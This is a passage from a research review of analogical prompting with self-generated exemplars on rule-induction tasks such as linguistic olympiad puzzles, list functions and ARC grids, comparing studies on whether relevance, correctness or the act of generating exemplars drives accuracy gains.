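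On modeLing, where Ramji and Ramji ran the baseline themselves, the same model gained 7.7 points on the same type of puzzle. The gain of 25 to 30 points on LINGOLY may mean that exemplars help more with hard puzzles. It may equally mean that the published baseline was low for reasons unrelated to exemplars. Claude 3 Opus, which the original team tested with its own prompt, scored 41% on the advanced Rosetta Stone puzzles, against GPT-4o's 26%. Switching to a different model of the same period, with an ordinary prompt, would therefore have produced more than half of the apparent gain on those puzzles.

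The improvement may also come from knowledge of the languages. The first stage names the target language and asks about its relatives, which may prompt a model to recall facts about the target language too. In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja et al. (2026) measured how much models rely on such knowledge by changing the spelling in LINGOLY's puzzles, which made the languages harder to recognise but kept the reasoning the same. The best reasoning models' scores dropped from about 0.59 to 0.48. Testing analogical prompting on these respelled puzzles could show whether the improvement comes from remembering a language or from working out its rules, at least if the prompt left out the language's name.

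### The comparisons that are missing

The experiment never had the generator write puzzles in unrelated languages. If exemplars in Finnish helped with Rapa Nui as much as exemplars in Māori, shared grammar couldn't be the reason. The Spanish puzzle is the closest to such a test, since Spanish is unrelated to any of the 19 languages, but it is a single puzzle, written by people, and it explains its reasoning, which the generated puzzles don't. The invented languages can't serve as unrelated ones either, because GPT-4o modelled them on the target language. Another useful control would be to repeat the ordinary baselines with the target language's name in the instructions, as in the two-stage prompts.

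The methods also had unequal token budgets, because two-stage prompting adds a second call. A fair comparison would use the same number of tokens another way, such as solving the puzzle several times and taking the most common answer. Llama-3.1-405B gained 76 questions from a higher token limit, which shows how much the limit can matter on these puzzles.

Ramji and Ramji did not check whether the exemplars were correct, because few people know these languages and a phrase may have more than one correct translation. They also couldn't use another model as a judge, because models scored near zero without the given data, which suggested that the models didn't know these languages.

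These reasons apply to the target languages more than to the exemplars, which were often in better-known ones. For Bangime, Aya-23-35B wrote some of its exemplars in Igbo, a Nigerian language with tens of millions of speakers:

| Igbo, according to Aya-23-35B | English |
|---|---|
| M uwe | I see you |
| M nwunye | We hear you |
| M gbuo | We bite the bone |

Even a reader who knows no Igbo can see that *M* seems to mean both "I" and "we" here, and that the last sentence has only one word left for "bite the bone". In another output, GPT-4o listed single words in Quechua and Nahuatl, such as the words for "eye" and "house", which can't illustrate word order. A dictionary would have been enough to check many of these examples. Even without experts in the rarest languages, it would have been a useful start to count such defects and compare them with the solver's right and wrong answers.

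Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of these results, with either the original models or newer ones. Attempting one would not be difficult, because Ramji and Ramji printed their prompts, both sets of puzzles are public, and anyone with enough computing power can still download and run Llama-3.1-405B.

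## Where do models fail on rule induction, and could generated examples help?

To solve a rule-induction task, a model has to propose a rule that fits the given data and then apply it to a new case. Analogical prompting also requires it to write a valid new problem of the same kind. Researchers have measured these three abilities separately. In 2023, the best models often proposed the right rule when given several attempts, but they made many mistakes applying it. In a small later study, most of the linguistic puzzles that models wrote were faulty. Self-generated examples might help a model think of a rule, but the model can't use them to check whether the rule is right, as it can with the given data.

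### Proposing a rule and applying it

Qiu and colleagues separated proposing rules from applying them by having GPT-4 write down its rule and a conventional computer program carry it out. GPT-4 proposes up to five rules, and the program applies each one to the given pairs and keeps the one that fits the most. If that rule fails on some pairs, GPT-4 gets the failures and proposes new rules, for up to three rounds. For list functions and grids, GPT-4 also translates each rule into Python so a computer can run it.

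The table shows the share of tasks in which the model answered every unseen case correctly. ACRE is a set of puzzles about which objects set off a machine.

| Task | GPT-4 answers directly | GPT-4 proposes rules, a program applies them |
|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 28.0% | 59.0% |
| MiniSCAN | 0.0% | 85.0% |
| List functions | 39.6% | 61.2% |
| MiniARC | 13.8% | 14.6% |

GPT-4 stated a working grammar for 85 of the 100 MiniSCAN tasks but solved none of the tasks by answering directly. When it had to apply its own grammars without the program, the share of tasks it solved fell from over 80% to almost zero. Extra attempts alone don't explain the improvement, because GPT-4 still solved no MiniSCAN tasks and only 38.0% of the list tasks when it answered directly five times and the most common answer counted.

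*Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap on 100 ARC tasks. GPT-4 solved 17% by answering directly. When it received a correct rule written by a person and worked out the answer in words, it solved 19%. When it turned the same kind of rule into a program for a computer to run, it solved 45%. The program method had an advantage, because GPT-4 could write eight programs for each rule and revise them. Even so, knowing the rule gave GPT-4 almost no benefit when it had to apply the rule itself.

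Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*, drew the opposite conclusion from list-function tasks, that finding the rule is harder than applying it. They say GPT-3.5 did much better with rules that GPT-4 had found. But the share of tasks GPT-3.5 solved rose only from 29.7% with its own rules to 34.4% with GPT-4's, while GPT-4 solved 56.2% with the rules it had found. If finding rules had been GPT-3.5's main difficulty, GPT-4's rules should have closed more of that gap.

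The favourable result for proposing rules also depends on the model and the number of attempts. *An Incomplete Loop* (2024) reports that most models other than GPT-4-turbo proposed inaccurate rules for an artificial language like MiniSCAN's. Wang, Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-4 propose 64 rules for each of 100 ARC tasks, and the proposals included a correct rule for only 49 of them.

Exemplars seem more likely to help a model propose rules than apply them. Qiu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to patch a failed rule instead of looking for a new one. For example, it changed "remove the value 2" to a rule that removes 6 if the list contains it and otherwise removes 2. Writing problems with several different rules might lead a model to consider more possibilities, though nobody seems to have tested this. A worked exemplar could also show how to apply a rule carefully, but GPT-4 still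 applied rules less accurately than the program did, even when told to reason step by step.

These scores are out of date. A current model with access to a computer can write and run a program that applies its rule, which prevents many application errors even without exemplars.

### Testing a rule against the given data

The main alternative to analogical prompting is to have the model state its rules and then test them on the input-output pairs in the problem. In Wang, Zelikman and colleagues' method, GPT-4 writes 64 possible rules for an ARC task, condenses them to eight, and writes eight programs for each. A computer runs the programs on those pairs. If none reproduces every output, GPT-4 receives the errors and revises the programs, for up to three rounds. The best program then produces the answer for the new input.

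They also tried skipping the verbal rules and having GPT-4 write programs straight away. These are the results on ARC, on list functions and on 1D-ARC, a simpler version of ARC in which each grid is a single row:

| Task | Direct answer | Programs only | Rules, then programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 17% | 23% | 30% |
| 1D-ARC | 39.6% | 61.1% | 73.1% |
| List functions | 31% | 59% | 69% |

The direct prompt had far fewer attempts, so the table doesn't compare the methods at equal compute. But 64 attempts are useful only if a good one can be recognised, and the given data make that possible.

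A small list function shows how. The problem supplies three pairs:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| [4, 7, 2, 9] | [7, 9] |
| [5, 1, 8] | [8] |
| [2, 6, 1, 3] | [6, 3] |

Suppose the model first generates the rule "keep the numbers greater than 5." This rule gives the correct outputs for the first two inputs, [7, 9] and [8]. For the third, it gives [6] instead of [6, 3], so the rule is wrong. "Keep the numbers greater than the first number" gives the correct output for all three inputs.

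If the model writes an exemplar using its first rule, "keep the numbers greater than 5," it might invent the pairs [1, 8, 6] → [8, 6] and [9, 3] → [9]. Both pairs follow that rule, so the exemplar looks correct and doesn't reveal that the rule is wrong for this problem. An exemplar about a different rule, such as reversing a list, might lead the model to compare inputs with outputs, but it would contain no evidence about this problem.

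The difference is easy to state in general. Let *f* be the true rule and *h* the model's proposal. The score of *h* on a set of pairs *D* is the share of them that it reproduces:

*s*(*h*, *D*) = (number of pairs (*x*, *y*) in *D* with *h*(*x*) = *y*) / (number of pairs in *D*)

Every *y* in the given data equals *f*(*x*), so a score below 1 proves that *h* differs from *f*. But if the model generates its own pairs by applying *h*, every *y* equals *h*(*x*), and the score is 1 whatever *f* is.

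A rule can pass the test and still be wrong. "Remove the first number and the smallest number" also reproduces all three outputs above. For the new input [6, 2, 9, 7, 3], it gives [9, 7, 3], while "keep the numbers greater than the first number" gives [9, 7]. Only another real pair could rule one of them out. Wang, Zelikman and colleagues used ARC tasks, which have richer data, and found only one task in which a program passed on all the given pairs but failed on the new case.

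Zhu and colleagues extended this kind of testing to whole families of problems that share their rules, such as addition in an unfamiliar base or working out how two relatives are related. The model solves up to 2,000 training problems and states each rule as it uses it. A rule enters a library if it occurs often enough and if the answers that relied on it were usually right. The model then receives the library with each new problem. These are GPT-4's scores with five exemplars and a chain of thought:

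| Prompt | Family relations | Addition in bases 9, 11 and 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No library | 50.6% | 57.4% |
| Library of tested rules | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| Same library with random conclusions | 9.9% | 23.7% |

The last row shows how much damage false rules can do when a prompt presents them as true. A mistake in an exemplar should matter less, because an exemplar about a different problem bears less directly on the answer. However, this library was filtered using known answers, and analogical prompting has none to check its exemplars against.

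Errors in the given data also lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues changed one or two numbers in the output of one list pair out of eight, and GPT-4 did substantially worse, even when warned that some pairs might be wrong. People's scores also fell, but by less. In the two-stage version of analogical prompting for linguistic puzzles, the prompt tells the solver to use the generated phrases alongside the real ones, so a false phrase could mislead it in much the same way as a false pair.

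### Models as puzzle writers

In *Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?*, Majmudar and Filatova (2025) tested whether models can write valid puzzles. They asked GPT-4o and o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, for beginner-level translation puzzles about word forms in Greek, Gujarati and Spanish. Each puzzle had to include answers and explanations, as a good exemplar would.

All the prompts described what makes a good puzzle and gave three reasons to reject one. The data may support a plausible but wrong solution, the account of the grammar may be inconsistent or unclear, or the data may lack something the solver needs. Some prompts also included one real puzzle and others included four. With two models, three languages and three kinds of prompt, this produced 18 puzzles. Majmudar and Filatova sorted them as follows:

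| Result | Puzzles |
|---|---|
| Valid | 6 |
| Impossible without outside knowledge of the language | 7 |
| Questions that only repeat the data | 4 |
| Mistake in the language | 1 |

For instance, one of GPT-4o's Spanish puzzles gave the solver only adjectives but asked for whole noun phrases. One of o1's Greek puzzles asked for "the small woman," which already appeared in the data with its translation. The six valid puzzles were mostly easy.

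Including real puzzles in the prompt did not reliably help. When given only the design principles, o1 wrote three valid puzzles out of three, while GPT-4o wrote none. With one real puzzle added, neither model wrote a valid one. That real puzzle presented its Lithuanian data as a conversation between friends, and all six puzzles the models wrote were also conversations, so they had copied its format without making their own puzzles solvable. With four real puzzles, GPT-4o wrote two valid puzzles and o1 wrote one. Each model wrote only three puzzles per prompt, which is too few to rank the prompts.

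Three successful olympiad contestants were also given three of the generated puzzles. All three solved the Spanish puzzle. They averaged 6.6% on the Greek one because the data were insufficient. One contestant got everything right on the Gujarati puzzle, another got everything wrong, and the third didn't attempt it because the number of speakers in the dialogue kept changing.

A puzzle that is useless in a competition may still help somewhat as an exemplar, since its phrases can contain true facts about a related language. But it is a bad demonstration of rule induction, because a model that knows Spanish can answer correctly even when the puzzle's data don't determine the answers. In that case, its worked solution demonstrates recall.

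Models already tend to rely on recall. In a puzzle on the Georgian alphabet, the solver has to match letters and read a place name as "Sakartvelo." GPT-4o did so, but o1 answered "Georgia," which is what the name means rather than what the letters spell. Majmudar and Filatova suspect that o1 worked out "Sakartvelo" and then replaced it with the English name.

Greek, Gujarati and Spanish are also much better documented than Rembong or Lamaholot, which GPT-4o used in Ramji and Ramji's experiment. Choudhary and colleagues discuss that experiment along with other studies that add data to linguistic puzzles. They note that most of these studies either don't fully explain how they created the data or use data that are linguistically implausible or unchecked by native speakers.

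A model can avoid some of these faults on grids and lists by writing the exemplar as code. In *GIFARC* (2025), a dataset of grid puzzles inspired by animated images, a model writes one Python function that creates input grids and another that applies the rule to them. Running both functions produces pairs that are certain to follow the rule, though they may still be too few or too similar for a solver to infer it. This method doesn't extend to Rembong, because there is no program that produces correct sentences in that language.

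### What makes a linguistic puzzle hard

Choudhary and colleagues labelled 64 puzzles for 50 grammatical features and compared the labels with the scores of ten models from 2023 and 2024 to find out which features models struggle with. Scores were most strongly linked to morphology, the way a language builds words from smaller meaningful parts such as prefixes and endings. GPT-4o tended to score lower on puzzles with more morphological features, with a correlation of −0.64 on a scale from −1 to 1.

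Scores were also lower when the data contained barely enough evidence for a feature, with a correlation of −0.57 for GPT-4o, and somewhat higher when the language resembled English (0.26). For example, most models completely solved a puzzle about the order of nouns and adjectives in Mapudungun, a language of Chile and Argentina that has the same order as English. On a similar puzzle in Mixtepec Zapotec, a Mexican language with the opposite order, the models got no more than 30% of the questions right.

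Choudhary and colleagues also ran an experiment, because correlations can't separate the effect of morphology from everything else that makes a puzzle hard. In nine puzzles, they marked the boundaries between the parts of each word, for example with a space. Llama-3-70B's score on a puzzle in Kutenai, a North American language, rose from 40% to 100%. In a Bangime puzzle, the model had treated a prefix as part of the verb "swim." After a space was added between them, it recognised the prefix and translated "The fish swims" correctly. Its score on a puzzle in Ayutla Mixe, whose words have many parts, stayed at 0%.

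They suspect that tokenization is partly to blame, because a model receives words in pieces that often don't match the meaningful parts. Self-generated exemplars can't change how the words are tokenized. A worked solution that splits words into meaningful parts might encourage the solver to do the same, but the exemplars in Ramji and Ramji's experiment were phrases and translations without any working. Self-generated exemplars are better suited to the other two difficulties. If they are correct, phrases from a related language could make a word order unlike English seem more likely, or add evidence for a feature that the data barely support.

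Majmudar and colleagues tested newer models in October 2025. They took Rosetta Stone puzzles, added the correct answers to the data, and shuffled the translations to turn each one into a Match-Up puzzle. The table shows averages of their published results for 16 such pairs. The contestants' scores come from the original competitions, and the experts were two experienced student solvers.

| Puzzles | Contestants | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Experts |
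|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosetta Stone, easier | 60.5% | 86.9% | 87.9% | 90.8% |
| Rosetta Stone, harder | 37.5% | 70.0% | 81.0% | 93.6% |
| Match-Up, easier | – | 77.0% | 76.4% | 99.0% |
| Match-Up, harder | – | 21.2% | 64.8% | 75.0% |

On Rosetta Stone puzzles, both models were well ahead of the average contestant, though not of the experts. Results on Match-Up puzzles were much more erratic. On a further 14 Match-Up puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored exactly 100% on nine and 0% on three. On the two harder puzzles about morphology, it averaged 93% in the Rosetta Stone format and 0% in the Match-Up format. The scoring exaggerates this pattern a little. Majmudar and colleagues gave zero to any answer in perfect alphabetical order, which they took as a sign that the model had given up, even if some pairs were right.

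In Match-Up puzzles, solvers also can't test a rule against known pairs, as they can with a list function. In the Rapa Nui puzzle, a solver can check the guess that *au* means "I" against each sentence and its translation. In a Match-Up puzzle, the solver has to guess the pairs too, so one mistake can make another look right. An exemplar from a related language might be especially useful there, because it could identify a few words to start from. Ramji and Ramji did report gains on Match-Up puzzles, but the baseline was doubtful.

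Both models in the table are more than a year old, so the best current ones may do better.

### Hidden rules in games and grids

Reasoning models sometimes do worse than other models at finding hidden rules. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, eight models read transcripts of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games with altered rules and had to state the rules. GPT-4o judged whether each stated rule matched the real one. Most models got over 90% of the ordinary rules right. For one unusual chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65%, while the reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, scored below 25%.

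This test measures only how well the models propose rules, since they never had to apply them. They also had no outside check on their proposals, unlike GPT-4 in the experiments with programs. Two people who read the failed reasoning of three of the models found that the most common fault was using arithmetic where it made no sense, such as on the suits of cards. Other failures came from generalising too soon or inventing rules that the transcript didn't support.

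The paper also offers a mathematical explanation. It treats reasoning as a series of noisy corrections to an estimate and concludes that error falls up to an ideal number of steps and then rises. That conclusion needs more than the noise. If the conditions are the same at every step and the errors are independent, the expected squared error after step *k* is

*E*ₖ = *ρE*ₖ₋₁ + *c*

where *ρ* and *c* are positive constants. A sequence of this kind never falls and then rises. A turning point requires the conditions to change, for example if later steps tend to address less relevant questions.

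The study tested three remedies, which were worked examples, a fixed plan for the reasoning, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. The examples helped most in poker and dice, and combining the remedies raised accuracy on some unusual chess and dice rules by 20 to 40 points. But the researchers supplied these examples and chose them to steer the models away from arithmetic. A model that wrongly does arithmetic on card suits might well do the same in examples it writes itself.

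Newer systems have made rapid progress on grid puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original ARC, the best entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Three other teams passed 85%. ARC-AGI-3 uses interactive games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with ARC Prize's standard software (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

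The software around the model makes a large difference on these games. With an adapter for OpenAI's own system, the same model scored 99.9%, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score after the company changed two settings, one that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and one that condensed its long history. The model needed a record of what it had already tried, which invented exemplars would not have given it.

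There appears to be no published test of self-generated exemplars on ARC, list functions or artificial languages. Two studies of grid puzzles come close. In *Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), the prompt gives a model a description of the type of rule, some example pairs and an output grid, and asks for input grids that would lead to that output. This tests whether a model can write new data for a puzzle, but not whether doing so helps it solve the puzzle. Chen, Wang and Wang tested real-world analogies for hidden rules, using one prompt to ask for an analogy and another to ask for a program to transform the grid. The analogy describes the rule, and the model never writes or solves a second puzzle.

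## What produces the gain: relevance, correctness or the act of generating?

Two experiments have looked for the cause of analogical prompting's gains and reached different conclusions, both stronger than their results support. Qin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Relevant or Random*, concluded that exemplars need to be correct but, on mathematics, don't need to be relevant. In their data, though, relevant exemplars did best on hard mathematics once a stronger model had supplied the exemplars' answers. Gwak and colleagues concluded that the exemplars hardly matter and that the benefit comes from creating them, but in their data, copying out an exemplar gave most of the benefit of inventing one.

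### What each explanation predicts

The most obvious explanation is that a relevant exemplar shows the model a method it can reuse. Correct exemplars might also help whatever their topic, for example by showing careful working. Inventing a problem might help because the model has to work out what kind of problem it is facing. Finally, any extra text might help, because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token and so can do more computation if it writes something before the answer.

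These explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes the exemplars and keeps the target problem the same:

| Source of the gain | With irrelevant exemplars | With corrected exemplars | With the same exemplars pasted into a new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The gain disappears | Little changes | The gain remains |
| Correctness | The gain remains | The gain grows | The gain remains |
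| Inventing a problem | The gain may shrink | Little changes | The gain disappears |
| Extra text | The gain remains | Little changes | The gain disappears |

More than one of them can be true. A relevant exemplar might help only when it is correct, for instance.

### Relevant problems and photosynthesis

Qin and colleagues tested relevance by changing a few words of the one-pass prompt. The original asks for relevant problems. Their other versions ask for problems that are "n/a" (not applicable) to the target, random problems of the same type, random problems of another type, or biology problems. One target problem from MATH asks how many pairs of positive integers *A* and *B* satisfy *AAA* + *BBB* = 666 in base seven. GPT-3.5-turbo's exemplars included these:

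| Request | Exemplar |
|---|---|
| Relevant | In some base, two three-digit numbers add up to 777, or to 888 if one of them is reversed. What is the base? |
| Not applicable | Solve 2*x* + 5 = 10. |
| Random, same type | What is the chance of drawing two red marbles from a bag? |
| Random, other type | How do you bake chocolate chip cookies? |
| Biology | How does photosynthesis work? |

For GSM8K and MATH, they drew three samples of 500 questions each. They also used the five BIG-Bench Hard tasks that Yasunaga and colleagues had tested. These are the average scores:

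| Exemplars | GSM8K | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 71.5% | 33.3% | 63.2% |
| Not applicable | 75.5% | 36.1% | 61.9% |
| Random, same type | 75.1% | 36.3% | 60.4% |
| Random, other type | 76.3% | 34.1% | 56.4% |
| Biology | 75.3% | 34.6% | 61.7% |

Relevant exemplars did worst on both mathematics sets. They came last in all three GSM8K samples, so a single unlucky sample can't be the reason. On BIG-Bench Hard they had the best average, though they led on only three of the five tasks. The largest difference was on temporal sequences, where the model scored 60.0% with relevant exemplars and 44.3% with unrelated ones on topics such as baking.

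The model did follow the instructions. Qin and colleagues measured how similar the exemplars were to the target problem by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. On GSM8K, relevant exemplars averaged 0.54 and biology ones 0.06, while the closest problems in the training set averaged 0.65. These scores measure similarity of wording and topic, not whether the problems need the same method.

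The experiment has no zero-shot baseline because Yasunaga and colleagues had already reported that relevant exemplars beat zero-shot prompting, so it is unclear whether irrelevant exemplars raised accuracy on mathematics or relevant ones lowered it. In their tests, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 75.0% on GSM8K with a zero-shot prompt, about the same as with irrelevant exemplars in this experiment. The comparison is rough because OpenAI updated the model over time, but it suggests that irrelevant exemplars had no effect and relevant ones lowered accuracy.

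A newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave similar results. It scored 74.8% on GSM8K with relevant exemplars and between 77.3% and 78.8% with the other kinds. Pushkin and colleagues measured 81.4% for the same model with a plain step-by-step instruction.

On BIG-Bench Hard, by contrast, Yasunaga and colleagues' zero-shot chain-of-thought scores average 53.0% across the five tasks, below every score in the last column. If the two experiments are comparable, exemplars of almost any kind improved accuracy on these tasks, and biology problems produced most of the gain that relevant problems did.

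### Are relevant exemplars more often wrong?

A problem that resembles a hard problem tends to be hard too. The relevant exemplar about number bases is worse than hard, because it has no answer. Suppose the number that gets reversed has the digits *a*, *b*, *c* in base *n*. Reversing it changes its value by

(*c* − *a*)(*n*² − 1)

which is a multiple of *n* + 1. The sum has to rise from 777 to 888, which is a rise of 111. In base *n*, 111 means *n*² + *n* + 1, or *n*(*n* + 1) + 1, and this leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n* + 1. So no base works, and any solution the model wrote for this exemplar was wrong.

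Qin and colleagues hand-checked 50 generated MATH exemplars of each of three kinds. They found that 62% of the relevant exemplars were correct, compared with 72% of the "not applicable" ones and 86% of the random mathematics problems. With samples of this size, the difference between 62% and 72% could be due to chance, but the difference between 62% and 86% probably isn't.

To test whether these errors mattered, they copied the exemplars from the model's output into a new prompt, which is in effect the two-stage version. They then replaced the exemplars' answers with either GPT-4's answers, which were mostly right, or random numbers.

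| Answers in the exemplars | GSM8K, relevant | GSM8K, not applicable | GSM8K, random | MATH, relevant | MATH, not applicable | MATH, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo's own | 71.2% | 73.8% | 72.0% | 37.0% | 39.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4's | 75.2% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 44.4% | 41.2% | 40.0% |
| Random numbers | 70.0% | 72.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 38.0% | 37.8% |

GPT-4's answers raised accuracy in every column, and random numbers lowered it. Qin and colleagues conclude that on mathematics the correctness of the exemplars matters and their relevance does not.

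The MATH results don't fit the second half of that conclusion. With GPT-4's answers, relevant exemplars went from last place to first, with an accuracy of 44.4% against 41.2% and 40.0% for the other two kinds. They gained 7.4 points, while the others gained 1.4 and 0.8. More of the relevant exemplars had been wrong, so they had more to gain, but they would have gained only about 2 points if each corrected answer had helped as much as it did for the other two kinds. Relevance may therefore help when it doesn't reduce correctness. The evidence is thin, since the scores seem to come from a single sample of 500 questions, where a lead of 3.2 points is 16 questions.

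The results on MATH don't fit well with the other half of the conclusion, that correct answers produce the gain. Making nearly all the relevant exemplars' answers wrong lowered accuracy by 1.0 point, while making nearly all of them right raised it by 7.4. If correctness were what mattered, the loss should have been larger, because 62% of the answers were already right. A likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4 supplied new working along with its answers, since the prompt format puts both in the same field. GPT-3.5-turbo would then have been learning from a stronger model's solutions to similar problems, and a model that writes its own exemplars can't get this help.

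### Five checked exemplars for every question

If correctness matters and relevance doesn't, the model doesn't need to write new exemplars for each question. Qin and colleagues had the model write a few problems once, checked them by hand, and put the same ones before every target problem. Accuracy was 75.7% on GSM8K and 36.8% on MATH with checked mathematics problems, and 77.9% and 34.9% with checked biology problems. The two averages are almost identical, and both are about four points above the average for relevant exemplars written for each question. Reusing the same problems also takes far less computation.

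Qin and colleagues printed all five biology problems in the 2024 version of the paper, and two are essentially math problems. One asks for the probability that two plants, each carrying one allele for red flowers and one for white, produce a white-flowered offspring (1/4). The other, which resembles a GSM8K question, asks how many fish there will be after six months if a population of 10 doubles every month (640). The remaining three, about kidneys, natural selection and antibiotics, contain no arithmetic.

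When Qin and colleagues gave the fixed exemplars wrong answers, average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH fell from 56.3% to 50.9% with mathematics exemplars and from 56.4% to 51.3% with biology exemplars. The second drop is odd because the biology answers are irrelevant to the test problems. Perhaps a prompt full of solutions that don't match their answers makes the model more likely to work carelessly, but the experiment can't show this.

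They also explicitly asked Llama-3.1-8B for correct exemplars. On GSM8K, it scored 80.3% when the prompt asked for similar and correct problems and 80.6% when it asked for different and correct ones, compared with 74.8% for the usual request for relevant problems. They don't report how many of these exemplars were correct, so the wording may have raised accuracy without making the exemplars more correct.

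Relevance thus made no difference on GSM8K when the exemplars were meant to be correct, but it seemed to help on MATH. This may be because nearly all GSM8K problems need the same few operations, so any correct exemplar shows them, while a MATH problem may need a technique that a random exemplar is unlikely to contain. Rule-induction puzzles resemble MATH in this respect, but relevant exemplars are also harder to generate correctly.

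Relevant exemplars did best on BIG-Bench Hard, but the reason remains unexplained because nobody checked the exemplars for correctness. The relevant exemplars were also no more similar to their target problems than the mathematics exemplars were to theirs.

### Writing an exemplar or reading it

Gwak and colleagues kept the exemplars relevant and compared the one-pass and two-stage versions, which they call "integrated" and "decoupled." One of their target problems asks how many ways there are to put five different balls into three different boxes. The model first wrote a smaller version with four balls and two boxes, gave its answer as 16, and then correctly answered 243 for the target problem. In the two-stage version, the smaller problem and its answer went into a new prompt before the target problem.

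The prompts asked for answers only, for the exemplar and the target problem alike, which is why GPT-4.1 got only about 49% on GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K, zero-shot | GSM8K, one pass | GSM8K, two stages | MATH, zero-shot | MATH, one pass | MATH, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.8% | 57.9% | 49.1% | 33.3% | 39.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 49.9% | 54.6% | 50.5% | 33.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% |
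| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.0% | 41.2% | 36.5% | 34.4% | 38.4% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.7% | 35.2% | 33.6% | 25.3% | 28.3% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.1% | 16.5% | 11.6% | 7.0% | 12.9% | 9.9% |

The one-pass version scored higher than the two-stage version in all ten comparisons. On GSM8K, it gained an average of 5.2 points over zero-shot prompting, compared with 0.4 for the two-stage version. On MATH, the average gains were 4.8 and 2.0 points, so the two-stage version, which used pasted exemplars, kept about two-fifths of the gain. Using four exemplars instead of one widened the gap for Llama-3.3-70B on GSM8K, raising its score to 38.2% in one pass and lowering it to 32.4% in two stages.

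Gwak and colleagues then ran three controls. In the first row below, the model wrote 50 random letters in place of an exemplar. In the next two rows, it received a pasted exemplar and copied it out before answering. In the last two, the pasted exemplar was the one the model had written in the one-pass version.

| Control | Model and test | Two stages | Control | One pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters | Llama-3.3-70B, GSM8K | 33.6% | 33.8% | 35.2% |
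| Copying out | GPT-4o, MATH | 32.6% | 35.9% | 37.9% |
| Copying out | Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH | 36.3% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Same exemplar | GPT-4o, GSM8K | 50.5% | 52.2% | 54.6% |
| Same exemplar | GPT-4o, MATH | 32.6% | 33.7% | 37.9% |

The same-exemplar control is good evidence that the one-pass version wasn't more accurate simply because it produced better exemplars. Random letters gave nearly half of the one-pass gain over zero-shot prompting, but this result is less informative because the full gain was only 2.5 points on 1,319 questions, and every difference in the row could be due to chance.

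In the most revealing control, the models copied problems instead of inventing them. This closed about two-thirds of the gap between the two versions for both models. Gwak and colleagues interpret the remaining third as evidence that creation is the main factor, but their results fit better with the view that most of the advantage comes from having the model write out the exemplar, even if it didn't invent it.

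The order of the text may explain why, since a model can draw only on earlier text as it processes each word. In the one-pass version, the target problem comes first, so the model can, in a sense, already be working on it while writing the exemplar. In the two-stage prompt, the exemplar comes first, so the model processes it without any information about the target problem. If the model then copies out the exemplar, the copy comes after the target problem, as in the one-pass version. Putting the target problem both before and after the pasted exemplar would be a simple test of this explanation, but Gwak and colleagues did not run it.

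### What the attention weights show

Gwak and colleagues also measured attention in Llama-3.1-8B while it wrote its answers. The model attended more to the exemplar in the one-pass version and more to the target problem in the two-stage version. Both differences were far too large to be due to chance. The extra attention to the exemplar appeared in roughly the first 13 and last 9 of the model's 32 layers. Gwak and colleagues argue that the one-pass version makes the exemplar easier to use both when the model first encodes the text and when it forms its answer.

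The order of the text could also explain this pattern. The exemplar comes immediately before the answer in the one-pass version, while the target problem does in the two-stage version. If models attend more to recent text, the same pattern would appear even if the exemplar were useless. The analysis covers only one model, the weakest of the five, and a high attention weight doesn't show that the text influenced the answer.

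### When the model may show its working

Another of Gwak and colleagues' experiments suggests that the ban on showing working shaped the results. They had Llama-3.3-70B explain in a sentence or two why it had chosen each exemplar, for instance to illustrate a tricky concept. This raised its GSM8K score from 35.2% to 45.5% in one pass and from 33.6% to 41.6% in two stages. Both gains are far larger than the 1.6-point gap between the two versions without explanations. The content of a pasted exemplar can evidently matter a good deal when it includes some reasoning.

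When the models wrote a full chain of thought, the one-pass version's advantage over zero-shot prompting on MATH shrank to about one point. The two-stage version scored 72.9% with GPT-4o-mini, 2.5 points below zero-shot prompting, and 78.7% with Gemini, 0.4 points above it. So writing exemplars mostly helped when the models could not otherwise write anything before answering, which is now unusual.

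Qin and colleagues let their models show their working, and their data allow a rough comparison of the one-pass and two-stage versions. Judging by the MATH scores, the pasted exemplars seem to come from the first of their three samples. If so, the one-pass version scored higher in all six comparisons on that sample, but by only two or three questions out of 500 when the exemplars were relevant.

### Why did the puzzles come out the other way?

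On linguistic puzzles, Ramji and Ramji found the reverse. The two-stage version helped strong models, while the one-pass version hurt every model tested with it. If the benefit came from the act of generating, pasted exemplars should have helped little on those puzzles, especially exemplars written by a different model. Several explanations could reconcile the results, but no one has tested them.

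The exemplars may differ in whether they give the model new information. A strong model already knows how to count balls in boxes, so it learns nothing new from a smaller version of the problem. A phrase from a related language could supply evidence about word order that the puzzle's data lack, and pasting the exemplar would preserve that evidence. But GPT-4o also improved sharply on puzzles for which it had invented the related languages, so this can't be the full explanation.

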